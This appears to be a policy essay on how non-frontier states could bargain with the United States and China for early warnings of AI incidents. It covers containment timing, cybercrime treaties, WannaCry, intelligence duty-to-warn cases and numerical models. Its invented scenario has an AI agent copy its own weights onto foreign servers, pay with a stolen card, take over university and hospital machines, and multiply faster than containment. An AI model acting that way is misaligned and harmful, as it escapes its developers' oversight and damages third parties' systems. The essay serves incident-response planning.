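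A police raid would also worry Washington, because the machines in the hall would hold the weights of some of the most valuable American models and a raid is a good opportunity to copy them. If asking for help puts the weights at risk, the offer gives Washington another reason not to disclose an incident. A host should therefore promise in writing to cut the power or the network, seal the hall, and leave the disks alone until the developer's staff arrive.

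OpenAI would need the Emiratis' help to stop a model only if its own engineers' commands to Abu Dhabi stopped working.

### Help that arrives only after a warning

A frontier state can accept a vote or a feed of network data and then say nothing about its next incident, but it can't get help containing an incident without disclosing it. If the United States doesn't tell Brazil about a copy of a model in São Paulo, the Brazilian police won't know to look for it and can't help. So Brazil doesn't have to detect or punish a broken promise to warn it.

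However, Brazil can't use this offer to bargain either. Once it knows about the copy, it will remove it for its own sake, whether or not Washington warned it or has been generous. Washington gains time by warning, since Brazil might otherwise take months to notice. The help a state receives, h in the inequality, is therefore larger when Brazil acts quickly and smaller when Brazil would soon have found the copy anyway.

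Washington also has to expect this help before it decides whether to warn, so the Brazilian government should prepare openly. It should publish what powers it has and its duty desk's phone number, and hold drills that American officials can watch.

### An invented incident, hour by hour

At 6pm on a Friday in San Francisco, an American developer discovers that an AI agent has copied itself, weights included, onto three foreign servers. In Frankfurt, where it is 3am on Saturday, the agent has rented a machine with a stolen card. In São Paulo, where it is 11pm on Friday, it has taken over a university's AI server. In Jakarta, where it is 9am on Saturday, it is on a hospital's research server. Every eight hours, each copy makes another one in the same country. If nobody acts, the number of copies after t hours is

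3 × 2^(t/8)

| Hour | Copies if nobody acts | Who must know by then | Orders needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | The duty desks at the three national CERTs, and a US agency | None yet |
| 8 | 6 | The hosting company, the university, the hospital and Indonesia's health ministry | Disconnect the three servers |
| 24 | 24 | Police, banks and large hosting companies in all three countries | Suspend linked accounts, freeze the payments, search for more copies |
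| 48 | 192 | CERTs in other countries that use the same software | Repair the flaw that let the agent in |
| 72 | 1,536 | New York's regulator, whose deadline falls about now | Keep cleaned machines offline until someone has checked them |

The first message should give the addresses of all three servers, the times, and a fingerprint of the copied file, a short string that lets others recognise the file without having it. Each desk needs all three addresses because the agent may move. The message should also ask staff to cut the network connection before the power, so investigators can still read the machine's memory.

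A quick call might even interrupt the copying. If the weights take up one terabyte and the line carries one gigabit per second, a copy takes about 2.2 hours. A desk that acts within the first hour can stop the transfer before it is half done, and an incomplete set of weights is probably useless.

Frankfurt is the easiest of the three, because the hosting company can suspend the account under its own rules and then check what else the customer rented. In Jakarta, somebody has to judge whether disconnecting the research server would affect patients. The hospital's managers may hesitate, and an order from the health ministry would protect them if something went wrong.

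Problems are most likely in São Paulo, where nobody at the university answers the phone on a Friday night and the network operator may want an order before it cuts off a customer. If the order has to wait for a judge at 9am on Monday, 58 hours will have passed, and the one copy in Brazil will have become about 150.

A single slow country can spoil the work of the others, so even small hosts have some importance. If Germany and Indonesia removed their copies immediately and Brazil never did, the total would still reach 1,536, only about 13 hours later than if no country acted.

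The doubling time is a guess, and growth would not continue at this rate for long, because large models run only on machines with many specialised chips and an agent would soon have trouble finding more. A smaller model could spread to ordinary computers, which would be worse. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down a system inside data centres is fairly straightforward, but it may not be feasible once the system has spread widely across personal computers.

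*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a short window in which a capable system has escaped but has not yet built up spare copies, so it still depends on machines that people can identify and switch off. That window could close before New York's 72-hour reporting deadline. A country should therefore ask for a phone call within an hour or two if an agent is copying itself, though three days is reasonable for a flaw in a web portal.

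Gruetzemacher also separates containment from what he calls threat neutralisation. Switching off the known copies stops the spread, but a dormant copy can restart it, so owners have to clean the machines before switching them back on. The host needs the developer's help with the cleaning because the developer knows what its model's files look like.

### Legal routes and their speeds

A government that wants evidence from another country usually sends a mutual legal assistance request, often through the two justice ministries. A 2014 assessment by the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, found that replies normally took six to 24 months and that investigators abandoned many requests. Translation was a major cause of delay, and requests often failed to meet the other country's legal requirements. Even if replies have become ten times faster since then,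 they would still take more than two weeks, so these requests are useful mainly for prosecuting somebody after an incident.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, set up a faster system by requiring each party to keep a contact point available day and night. Papua New Guinea became the 82nd party in May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). In June 2023, the network's secretariat tested only whether the contact points would reply. Over 90% of the parties replied within 24 hours and all of them within 30 hours, according to the Council of Europe's *2024 Meeting of the 24/7 Network of Contact Points* (2024). In the invented incident, the three copies would have become 24 by the end of the first day.

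The contact points also have limited duties. *24/7 Points of Contact under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention* (2022), a guide from Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, lists giving technical advice and legal information, preserving data, collecting evidence and locating suspects. The advice can include how to stop an attack, but the treaty doesn't require a contact point to switch off a server. The Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2025) counts 67 contact points in the police, 17 in prosecution services and only two in cybersecurity bodies, so a police officer who receives a request for help with containment will have to find an engineer.

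A further problem is that the network exists to help with criminal offences, and an AI incident may not be one. Under the convention, breaking into a computer is an offence when somebody does it intentionally. If an agent copied itself without anyone at the developer intending it, a careful prosecutor might conclude that there was no crime. Police can open a case before they know who the culprit is, but here the developer's call would tell them. A Council of Europe working group is studying how the convention applies to AI, and this would be a good question for it to settle.

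The fastest lawful route is for the frontier state to tell the host what it knows without asking for anything. Article 26 of the convention allows a party to send another party information from its own investigations without a prior request, and to require the recipient to keep it confidential. The host can then open its own case and use its own powers the same day, with no foreign request to translate or approve. The 2014 assessment recommended considering this, mainly as a way of sharing evidence sooner. The benefit is greater for containment, because the host can act on the warning alone.

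A second protocol to the convention would let contact points ask for data from service providers in an emergency. It defines an emergency as a serious and imminent risk to somebody's life or safety, so a copy on a university server might not qualify. CADE's *Costa Rica ratifies Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* describes Costa Rica as the fourth country to ratify the protocol, which needs five ratifications to enter into force.

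The Budapest network's members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Norway and Australia, according to the Council of Europe's list. China, India and Indonesia are not members, and neither is the United Arab Emirates, which will host the largest American AI site abroad. China has signed a newer UN convention against cybercrime, but more than a year after the signing ceremony, its members still haven't agreed on rules of procedure (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). For now, countries outside the Budapest network will have to rely on direct calls between CERTs. These calls need no treaty, but the CERT receiving one has to know which ministry or court can issue an order at a weekend.

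### WannaCry

The best-known case of help from an unexpected place came during the attack by WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. On 12 May 2017 it spread to more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It used EternalBlue, a tool for hacking Microsoft software that thieves had allegedly stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and that had leaked online in April, according to TechCentral. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

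Marcus Hutchins, a young British security researcher, noticed that the program checked for an unregistered web address made of nonsense characters. He bought the address for £8.50 to monitor the attack. The program was written to stop if the address answered, so he had set off a kill switch by accident. His purchase prevented a great deal of damage in both Britain and New York.

The United States, where EternalBlue was made, thus got valuable help from abroad. But Washington hadn't asked for it, and Britain could not have promised it in advance. An AI agent is also unlikely to have a kill switch that anyone can activate for £8.50. An official can reasonably conclude that talent exists outside the frontier states, and that a researcher in her country might find a weakness if given a sample early enough.

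WannaCry infected English hospitals despite earlier warnings. The NSA had reportedly told Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft released a fix in March. *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found that the health service's technology agency, NHS Digital, sent hospitals critical alerts in March and April but had no power to make them act. Every health service organisation that WannaCry infected was running Windows without the fix or in a version that Microsoft no longer supported.

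WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts, including 46 that were not locked out of their machines. Some of those 46 had shut down email and other systems themselves because no central advice had reached them in time. The attack began in the morning, but NHS England took charge only at 6.45pm. Staff shared news on WhatsApp because their email was down. Nobody had rehearsed the national response plan locally. Uncoordinated containment caused some of the health service's estimated loss of more than 19,000 appointments.

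The cleanup took months. Between 15 May and mid-September, officials found another 92 organisations whose computers were contacting Hutchins' address, though some may have been doing so as part of their security work.

### When the help is worth little

In many AI incidents the developer needs no foreign help, because everything happens on its own computers. The attack on Hugging Face came close to this. The models ran at OpenAI, which could stop them by itself and needed outsiders only to cancel stolen keys and repair the damage. Gruetzemacher puts incidents that a developer can easily stop by itself in his lowest class. So far the case for offering help with containment rests on the possibility of a model copying itself abroad, and the public record of 2026 contains no such incident.

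Washington may also act without asking Germany for help. Gruetzemacher expects that dealing with a deeply embedded system will take either coordination or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". The simplest way for Washington to act abroad is through an American cloud company. If Amazon owned the Frankfurt machine, a US agency could ask Amazon to switch it off, and Germany's help would add little. Beijing has no such influence over Amazon, so it would need the German government more.

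Governments have deleted software from computers in other countries before. In 2019 French police took over a server near Paris that controlled Retadup, a malicious program, and used it to remove the program from about 850,000 infected computers, most of them in Latin America. This went well, but Retadup was fairly simple. Deleting files from a hospital server in Jakarta could interrupt treatment, and Indonesian staff who noticed an American intruder might take it for an attack.

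Indonesia could agree in advance to let a registered developer send a shutdown command to copies of its own model on Indonesian machines, provided the developer calls the national CERT first. Without that permission, the developer's engineers might be breaking Indonesian law. Indonesia would give up little by granting it, and Washington can't get it anywhere else.

A country that responds slowly has much less to offer. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to read OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach, and at the invented rate one copy would have become about 23 in that time. American officials who remember that delay will not expect much help from Australia on a weekend night.

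Countries can fix this fairly cheaply. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, measures set up in advance that work automatically, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. A ministry could sign a standing order that lets the duty desk disconnect for 12 hours any server matching a developer's fingerprint, with a judge reviewing the decision afterwards. Hospitals and power stations would need separate rules, since a false alarm there could hurt people. The cross-border rapid response teams that Chatham House proposes would help countries that can't staff their own desk. After a few drills, the official could put a figure in her offer, such as a median of 40 minutes between the phone call and the disconnection.

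## Judging whether the offers outweigh the cost

An Australian official could now make the United States a decent offer. Developers that report early would pay smaller fines, Australia's CERT would answer questions about its logs, and a duty desk would disconnect an infected server within the hour. The United States could still refuse, and sceptics give four reasons to expect that it will. Each reason holds for some incidents, so the official needs to know which incidents those are before spending money on the offer.

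### Secrets worth more than any offer

The simplest objection is that anything non-frontier states can offer is small compared with what is at stake in AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites an estimate that private investors put almost $286 billion into American AI in 2025, and says that five US technology companies may spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. The gains from leading in AI could be larger still. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure other countries about its AI programme, discusses the fear that a small lead could grow into a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lasting ability to get one's way over every other state, though it calls the technical possibility deeply uncertain. An essay from Forethought, a research group, describes a scenario in which the United States produces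 99% of world output.

If officials believe even part of this, a small chance of giving away some of the lead is expensive. Suppose Washington values its lead at $10 trillion and would lose 1% of that if Beijing obtained a full account of how a model escaped. If sending the account carries a 2% chance of such a leak, the expected cost is $2 billion. Recognition of American test results, in the earlier example, was worth $150 million to a developer, less than a thirteenth of that cost.

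Washington may also doubt that the recipient can keep a secret. Leicht (2025) argued in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* that if the great powers come to treat AI mainly as a military resource, they will guard their best systems closely and worry that third countries are easier to spy on. Middle powers would then have to pick a patron and prove that they can police leaks, as members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance do.

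States can respond by asking for less information. Nearly all of the $2 billion cost comes from details about the model, which a protective notice leaves out. If a notice in the wrong hands would cost Washington a millionth of its lead, the same calculation gives $200,000, and $150 million looks like a generous price. The remaining costs are mostly the developer's lawsuits and embarrassment, which a country can help reduce.

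Asking for less information doesn't help when the existence of the problem is itself secret. Suppose an American model found a way to disable a common type of power station controller. Any useful notice to operators abroad would have to mention the controller, and a competent rival could work out the rest. The best hope in such cases is a fix released without an explanation, like the Microsoft update that protected everyone who installed it from WannaCry without any government having to warn another. A country that wants this kind of protection needs its hospitals and power companies to install updates promptly more than it needs an agreement with the United States.

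The sceptics are right that full accounts of incidents and warnings about the most dangerous capabilities can reveal secrets, but not every warning does.

### The American duty to warn

Another objection is that frontier states warn others for free when it suits them and otherwise not at all, so any offer would be either unnecessary or useless. One can test this against the practice of American intelligence agencies, which warn foreigners and adversaries without getting anything in return.

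After al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998, killing mostly Kenyans, the US government put more emphasis on sharing warnings of threats, according to an Associated Press explainer in Newsday (2024). In July 2015 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, made this a formal "duty to warn". An agency with credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping has to warn the intended victim or whoever protects them, even if the victim is not American.

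FAS's *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015) lists large exceptions to the duty. Agencies can stay silent if a warning would unduly endanger their staff, sources or operations, if the victim already knows, or if the victim is a terrorist or drug trafficker. They can also deliver the message anonymously. No court or statute forced them to accept the duty. Congress has since written rules for part of it, but the statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3374*, refers to warning US persons inside the United States.

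On 3 January 2024, two suicide bombers killed at least 95 people in Kerman, Iran, at a ceremony for General Soleimani, whom American forces had killed four years earlier. The United States had privately warned Iran a week before the bombing, according to CBS News' *Biden administration warned Iran before terror attack* (2024), and this was not its first such warning to Iran. Nobody outside the two governments knows whether Iran acted on the warning.

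The warning to Russia two months later was more detailed. A Washington Post story in the Sun Journal reports that on 6 March American officials told Moscow that Islamic State was planning an attack, and named the Crocus City Hall concert venue as a possible target. Giving an adversary a specific target is unusual because it can reveal the source of the information. The warning also mentioned a synagogue, and the next day Russia's security service announced that it had stopped an attack on one. On 19 March President Putin publicly called the Western warnings blackmail. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall.

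Neither government gave Washington anything for these warnings, and Washington had sanctions on both. So the sceptics are right that states give some warnings without getting anything in return. An American official told CBS News that the government gives such warnings partly because it doesn't want innocent people to die. The inequality has no term for this motive, since it counts only what the frontier state itself stands to gain or lose. If v is the weight a state puts on preventing harm abroad, it belongs on the left side with the payment and the help. When the warning is about a bomb in a crowd, v alone can outweigh the cost.

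It is harder to test whether Washington "otherwise" stays silent, because silence usually leaves no public evidence. In the best-known suspected case, campaigners accused American agencies of knowing about the plot to kill Jamal Khashoggi, a journalist living in the United States, and failing to warn him. Saudi agents killed him in Istanbul in 2018. The agencies have to record their decisions about warnings, but in 2021 a federal appeals court let them refuse to confirm or deny that any records about Khashoggi existed.

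More recent evidence comes from Ukraine. In October 2026, CBS News' *U.S. may have withheld warnings to Ukraine of Russian strikes* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said intelligence warnings were missing before attacks that killed six people and cut power to 600,000. American officials blamed a technical fault in bad weather, and Kyiv doubted that explanation, according to Life.ru's *CBS* (2026), a summary by a Russian outlet that receives state funding. The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. again failed to give early warning on Kyiv ballistic strike* (2026) relayed a report of a second missed warning on 19 October, after intelligence sharing had resumed. It isn't clear that anyone withheld warnings on purpose, but a country that depends on a single state for warnings can't easily tell a technical fault from a decision to withhold them.

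The free warnings concerned imminent, deadly attacks by Islamic State, which Washington, Tehran and Moscow all regard as an enemy. Americans were also in danger in Moscow, and none of the warnings embarrassed an American company. An AI incident at OpenAI or Anthropic, by contrast, starts in the United States and usually threatens servers more than lives. The duty to warn doesn't apply to threats from the US government itself, so agencies have much more experience warning about other people's attacks than about their own side's mistakes.

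The directive's wording also fits AI poorly. It covers intentional killing, but an AI agent could shut down a hospital system without anyone intending it. emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks* (2015), a blog post on the new directive, raised the possibility that a serious hack could count as a threat of bodily harm, but the directive would still not cover most break-ins. The Medicare breach put nobody in physical danger, so American intelligence officers would have had no duty to warn Australia even if they had known about it in June.

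On this evidence the sceptics describe American behaviour fairly well, but offers can still matter for incidents that are serious enough for Australia to want a warning but not deadly enough for Washington to volunteer one. Washington already warns of deadly threats without asking for anything in return, so Australia should offer nothing for those warnings and simply request written confirmation that the duty to warn covers AI systems that endanger life, whether or not anyone intended them to. It could also ask that, for less serious incidents, agencies presume they will warn and be allowed to do so anonymously, as under the duty to warn.

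The recipient of a warning also has to stay alert after it arrives. On 7 March the US embassy publicly told Americans to avoid large gatherings for 48 hours, and some American officials speculated that Russian security services relaxed when nothing happened in the following days. Recipients could relax in the same way if an AI agent went quiet for two weeks. The desk that receives a warning should ask the sender when it expires and treat it as active until the sender says otherwise.

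All of this evidence is American, and an official shouldn't assume that Beijing behaves in the same way.

### Keeping the other side to the bargain

No court can enforce a bargain over warnings, so Australia would have no recourse if the United States accepted its data and then hid an incident. The United States, in turn, couldn't make a frank account of an incident secret again once an Australian minister had read it out in parliament. Sceptics conclude that neither side will risk going first.

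American policy also changes quickly. According to Brookings, Washington required licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China in 2025 and later reversed the decision. Washington also imposed and then lifted the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. A decision by one department may undo an agreement made with another.

The usual remedy is to pay in stages. A benefit that Australia hands over in full at the start does nothing to encourage a warning two years later. A benefit that arrives every year, and stops if Australia catches the other side hiding an incident, gives Washington something to lose. Suppose it is worth 10 a year, on the same invented scale as the other terms, and Washington values each year's benefit at 90% of the year before. The future payments are then worth

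10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 90

which adds 90 to L, the penalty for having hidden an incident. With a 30% chance of discovery, this makes silence more costly by 27. If Australia would realistically restore the benefit after three years, the loss is only about 24, and the deterrent shrinks to about 7.

The strength of the deterrent therefore depends on whether Australia would really stop. It would hesitate to ban a model that its banks rely on. It could much more easily stop accepting American test results, end fast-track approvals or cut off a regular feed from its decoy servers, because none of these would hurt Australians much. A Chatham House chapter on sovereign AI for middle powers advises countries to put in writing the conditions under which either side may suspend an arrangement. That would help Australia, because a suspension under an agreed clause looks less hostile.

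Each stage can also be larger than the last. The two sides might begin by exchanging phone numbers, then trade protective notices for lighter fines, and only after that trade event notices for recognition of tests. Neither side should owe the other more at any stage than it would lose if the exchange ended.

A state can make its promise more believable by accepting a cost. *Demonstrating Restraint* sorts costly signals into four kinds, and each has a version for warnings:

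- Tying hands means accepting a cost that falls due only if the state breaks its word. The US president could announce publicly that American developers will warn Australia within 72 hours.
- Sunk costs are gone whatever happens next, such as money spent on building a duty desk.
- Instalment costs recur. A US liaison officer at the Australian CERT costs something each year, and colleagues would notice if Washington withdrew her.
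- Reducible costs are paid at the start but shrink if the state behaves. A developer could leave a deposit with the Australian government and get it back after five years without a hidden incident.

The deposit is the most useful of these to a country that doubts it could collect a fine, because it would already have the money. But the deposit has to be large, since at a 30% chance of discovery, a deposit of 100 deters only as much as a certain loss of 30.

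Australia also has to show that it can be trusted, and it can do this alone. An Act of Parliament that exempts warnings from freedom of information requests and bars prosecutors from using them against the sender would bind later ministers better than a letter would. Australia should probably pass it before asking for anything, since American lawyers will have read the tabled emails about the Medicare breach.

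Audits raise the chance of discovering that a developer failed to give a warning. An auditor would visit the developer once a year, pick incident records at random, and check whether each incident should have led to a warning. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents, so suppose a developer has 80 records, five of them for incidents that should have led to a warning but did not. Reading ten records gives about a 50% chance of finding at least one of the five, and reading 20 gives about 77%.

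The odds are worse for a single hidden incident. Reading ten of the 80 records gives a 12.5% chance of finding it, which raises an existing 30% chance of discovery to only about 39%. To reach 60%, the auditor would have to read about 35 records. That would still take perhaps a few weeks, so she might as well read all 80.

American companies won't let Australian officials browse their files, but an American auditor could read the records and tell Canberra in one sentence whether the company had reported everything it was supposed to. Companies do sometimes let outsiders in, as OpenAI did when METR's staff spent six days there after the Hugging Face attack. The harder problem is that an audit covers only what the company wrote down. OpenAI had no record of the Medicare breach for 54 days, so an audit in July would have missed it.

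Drills are cheaper than audits, but they test different things. A test call at 3am shows whether anyone answers, whether the keys work, and whether the person in Canberra can reach Services Australia. It doesn't show whether Washington would call about an incident that embarrassed it. Even so, Kelly and colleagues are probably right that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before their first crisis. The same goes for smaller countries, because an official is more likely to call someone she has spoken to before.

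Payment in stages, a suspension clause, audits and drills can't enforce a deal, but they limit how much either side can lose by trusting the other. That is enough for small warnings. The sceptics are right that nobody should rely on these measures yet for a deal that requires full accounts of incidents.

### Coalitions that split

A single middle power has little to offer, so several could bargain together. Sceptics argue that the group would break up as soon as Washington or Beijing offered one member a better deal.

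The most ambitious plan for collective pressure comes from Conjecture, an AI company in London, and ControlAI, a campaign group. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a summary of their paper, aims to stop the development of AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Its goal is not to obtain warnings, but it shows what serious pressure would involve. Member countries would restrict exports of AI chips and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. Anyone who pursued forbidden research would face stronger export controls, then targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally economic isolation. In extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence. Members would also have to accept compliance checks such as those in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025),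 a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead.

Two features of the plan are meant to hold the coalition together. The agreement takes effect only when members account for at least 20% of the world's economy and 20% of its population, so no country has to join only a few others in confronting a superpower. After that, members impose each penalty at the same time, which spreads any retaliation among them.

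The economic threshold looks reachable, since the EU and Japan together produce roughly a fifth of world output. The population threshold is much harder to reach. A fifth of the world is about 1.6 billion people, and the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have fewer than 800 million. The coalition would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia and Brazil, and these countries have quite different interests.

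Leicht, who also doubts that market leverage will last, calls the plan admirably honest about what it would take, but criticizes it as "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps and great rewards for defection". Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 1,000 to each member, and one country's membership raises the chance of success by one percentage point. Staying is then worth 10 to that country. If staying also exposes it to American sanctions that do 50 worth of harm, it does better to leave and hope the others succeed. The same reasoning applies to every member. The coalition could punish countries that leave, but then fewer would join.

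Leicht's criticism is convincing for a plan of this size. It is much weaker for a group that only wants short notices about faulty servers, because Washington has less reason to impose sanctions over such a request and members lose almost nothing by staying in. If Washington tried to break up the group by offering notices to Japan alone, Japan would get what it wanted, and the others would be no worse off than if they had never asked. Members could also agree to forward any protective notice they receive to the rest of the group unless the sender forbids it, so Washington would gain little by offering notices to only some of them.

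But even modest groups split. France at first opposed the EU joining Pax Silica, according to Brookings, although Japan and South Korea had already signed. Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea then built up its own industry (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). Both are among the countries that any AI coalition would most want as members. Only five of the original signatories of the September statement on frontier models (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) also signed the Paris Declaration, which Government.nl published seven weeks later.

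The United States may discourage such groups. The draft State Department letter, which Brookings quotes, rules out membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft doesn't name China, so officials could apply it even to a club of middle powers with no ties to Beijing. Washington could also attach conditions to chip licences or use its security relationships to keep countries out of these groups. It is not known whether Washington will send the letter.

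Chatham House sees middle powers as choosing between aligning with a superpower and coordinating with each other. In its commentary on cyber threats, it favours coordination and suggests that countries negotiate as a bloc on two interests they share with the big AI companies: trust, since governments are customers, and stability, since nobody wants a system-wide failure. Its October 2026 piece, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?*, urges Britain to help bring this about. But the chapter on sovereign AI calls alignment the most coherent path for many middle powers, citing the United Arab Emirates, which used its money and energy to get good terms. It also warns that a junior partner has little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change.

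Forethought's essay leans towards alignment too. It advises middle powers to take advantage of the United States' need for their help to beat China. That need gives real leverage to Japan and the Netherlands, which make equipment that American chip companies can't do without. Brookings argues that such positions shouldn't be used to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. Most other countries have hardly any of this leverage.

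To get warnings, a country can combine alignment with one superpower and coordination with other non-frontier states. Alignment works better for getting full accounts of incidents, since Washington will only send those to a few governments it trusts with secrets. But it brings no warnings from the other superpower, which matters to a country such as Indonesia, where people use both American and Chinese models. Coordination works better for detection, because ten CERTs that compare alerts can find what one would miss, and they don't need a superpower's consent. A coordinating group should be small and technical. According to the chapter on sovereign AI, small groups will probably coordinate more easily than large, diverse ones, and sharing works best when members trust each other and face a common threat. The Nordic countries, or Singapore and its neighbours, could start with a shared list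 of duty desks and a rule about forwarding notices.

### Running the inequality

All four arguments are partly about size, so it helps to put numbers into the earlier test, in which a state warns if b + h + q(E + L) is greater than C. Take a cost of warning C of 100, a payment b of 10, help h worth 20, a discovery probability q of 0.3, a loss E of 80 if the incident comes out anyway, and an added penalty L of 40 for having hidden it. All of these are invented. The left side is

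10 + 20 + 0.3 × (80 + 40) = 66

and the state stays silent. Doubling the payment brings the total to 76, which is still too little. Raising q to 0.6 brings it to 102, just enough. A narrower warning that cuts C to 60 also succeeds, with the left side still at 66.

A confidential warning may still leak, so it may not save all of E. The result for q depends heavily on how much it saves, so the table repeats the calculation for warnings that save all, half or none of E.

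| Change | Cost to beat | Saves all of E | Saves half of E | Saves none of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 66, silent | 54, silent | 42, silent |
| Payment doubled to 20 | 100 | 76, silent | 64, silent | 52, silent |
| q raised to 0.6 | 100 | 102, warns | 78, silent | 54, silent |
| Warning narrowed | 60 | 66, warns | 54, silent | 42, silent |
| Warning narrowed further | 40 | 66, warns | 54, warns | 42, warns |
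| Payment, q and first narrowing together | 60 | 112, warns | 88, warns | 64, warns |

A narrow enough warning is still worth giving under almost any other numbers. Once C falls below b + h, which is 30 here, the state warns even if it is certain that nobody would ever find out. But a terse notice may also bring less help. If the first narrowing halves h to 10, the left side drops to 56 and the state stays silent at a cost of 60.

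Small payments also fail to offset the cost of high-cost warnings under most of the values one might assume. A payment adds only its own value, so closing the gap of 34 would take a payment of more than 44 instead of 10. Doubling the chance of discovery, q, does more than doubling the payment, b, whenever q(E + L) is larger than b, and here it is 36 against 10. If q is only 0.05, the chance of discovery adds just 6 and a payment is the better use of money, though doubling either one would still leave a gap.

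Better detection is enough on its own only when secrecy carries a heavy penalty or an honest warning limits the damage. If a warning saves none of E, even certain discovery adds only 40, and the total of 70 falls short of 100. Because detection alone can fall short, there is good reason to promise early reporters better treatment, which widens the gap between reporting an incident and having it discovered.

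Some costs are too high to outweigh. Even if discovery is certain and all of E counts, the left side is at most 150. If Washington puts the cost of a warning at 200, it will stay silent, and Australia should ask for a smaller warning instead.

The values are probably different for Beijing. Support for WAICO might make b 30, while incidents inside Chinese developers are harder to discover, so q might be 0.1. The left side is then 62, about the same as for Washington, but more of it comes from the offer. A narrower request would just about succeed with Beijing too.

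### Three incidents compared

The numbers also vary by incident, and the incident matters more than which country is asking. The table uses three incidents. In one, agents take over an internal service at a developer's laboratory, and staff stop them before they reach the internet. In another, an agent copies itself onto servers in several countries. In the last, a thief copies the weights of a leading American model to an unknown place.

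| | Inside a developer's systems | Spreading through foreign networks | Theft of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access and recognition | Matters most, through a legal duty to report | Gets the developer to call sooner | Can require a report |
| Legitimacy and institutions | Some help in sharing a full account later | Contact lists, a neutral host | Little |
| Network data | None | Helps to find the copies | Matters most, if it shows where the files went |
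| Help with containment | None | Matters most | Useful for a few hours, if the files are on local servers |
| Left side against cost | 16 against 60 | 178 against 80 | 88 against 300, or 60 for a search request |
| Are the sceptics right? | Mostly | Mostly not | About a full account, yes |

For the incident inside the laboratory, the calculation uses a payment of 10, no help, a q of 0.1, an E of 20 and an L of 40. Foreign sensors can't detect the incident, and foreign police have nothing to switch off. A law helps only if someone checks compliance. Raising the penalty tenfold to 400 increases the left side from 16 to 52, still short of 60, but if audits also raise q to 0.2, it reaches 94. Few non-frontier states other than the EU could both impose that penalty and carry out the audits. Fortunately, other countries have the least need of an urgent warning about this incident, and a report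 some months later would serve most of them.

The spreading agent is the best case for bargaining. Help is worth 60 because the frontier state can't lawfully reach the machines, and discovery is 90% likely because the copies are on other people's servers. With a payment of 10, an E of 80 and an L of 40, the total is 60 + 10 + 0.9 × (80 + 40) = 178. Washington would have good reason to warn even without the payment, so a country should spend its effort on its duty desk. The sceptics still have a point about countries that respond slowly. If Australia responded too slowly for its help to be worth anything, the total would fall to 118, and Washington might warn Germany first.

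Theft is the hardest to judge. A full account would show the world how to steal American weights, and might reveal an intelligence source if spies had identified the thief, so the cost is 300. With help worth 50, a q of 0.2, an E of 100 and an L of 40, the left side is only 88. European law does better than bargaining here, because the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches covers stolen weights, which California's reporting law usually leaves out.

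But although the developer knows what the thief took, it doesn't know where the files went. A foreign CERT might have a record of a terabyte arriving at a rented server one night, and Washington could ask a dozen CERTs to search for transfers of that size at particular times. These requests would reveal far less than a full account, so the cost might be 60, and the left side would be enough to outweigh it.

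A search request is also a warning, since any competent CERT that receives one will guess that someone has stolen a large model. A country could agree in advance to run such searches quickly and keep them confidential, on condition that it may tell its own hospitals and banks to prepare for more capable cyberattacks. The search may well fail, because a careful thief would encrypt the files and send them in small pieces, but the country would still have been warned.
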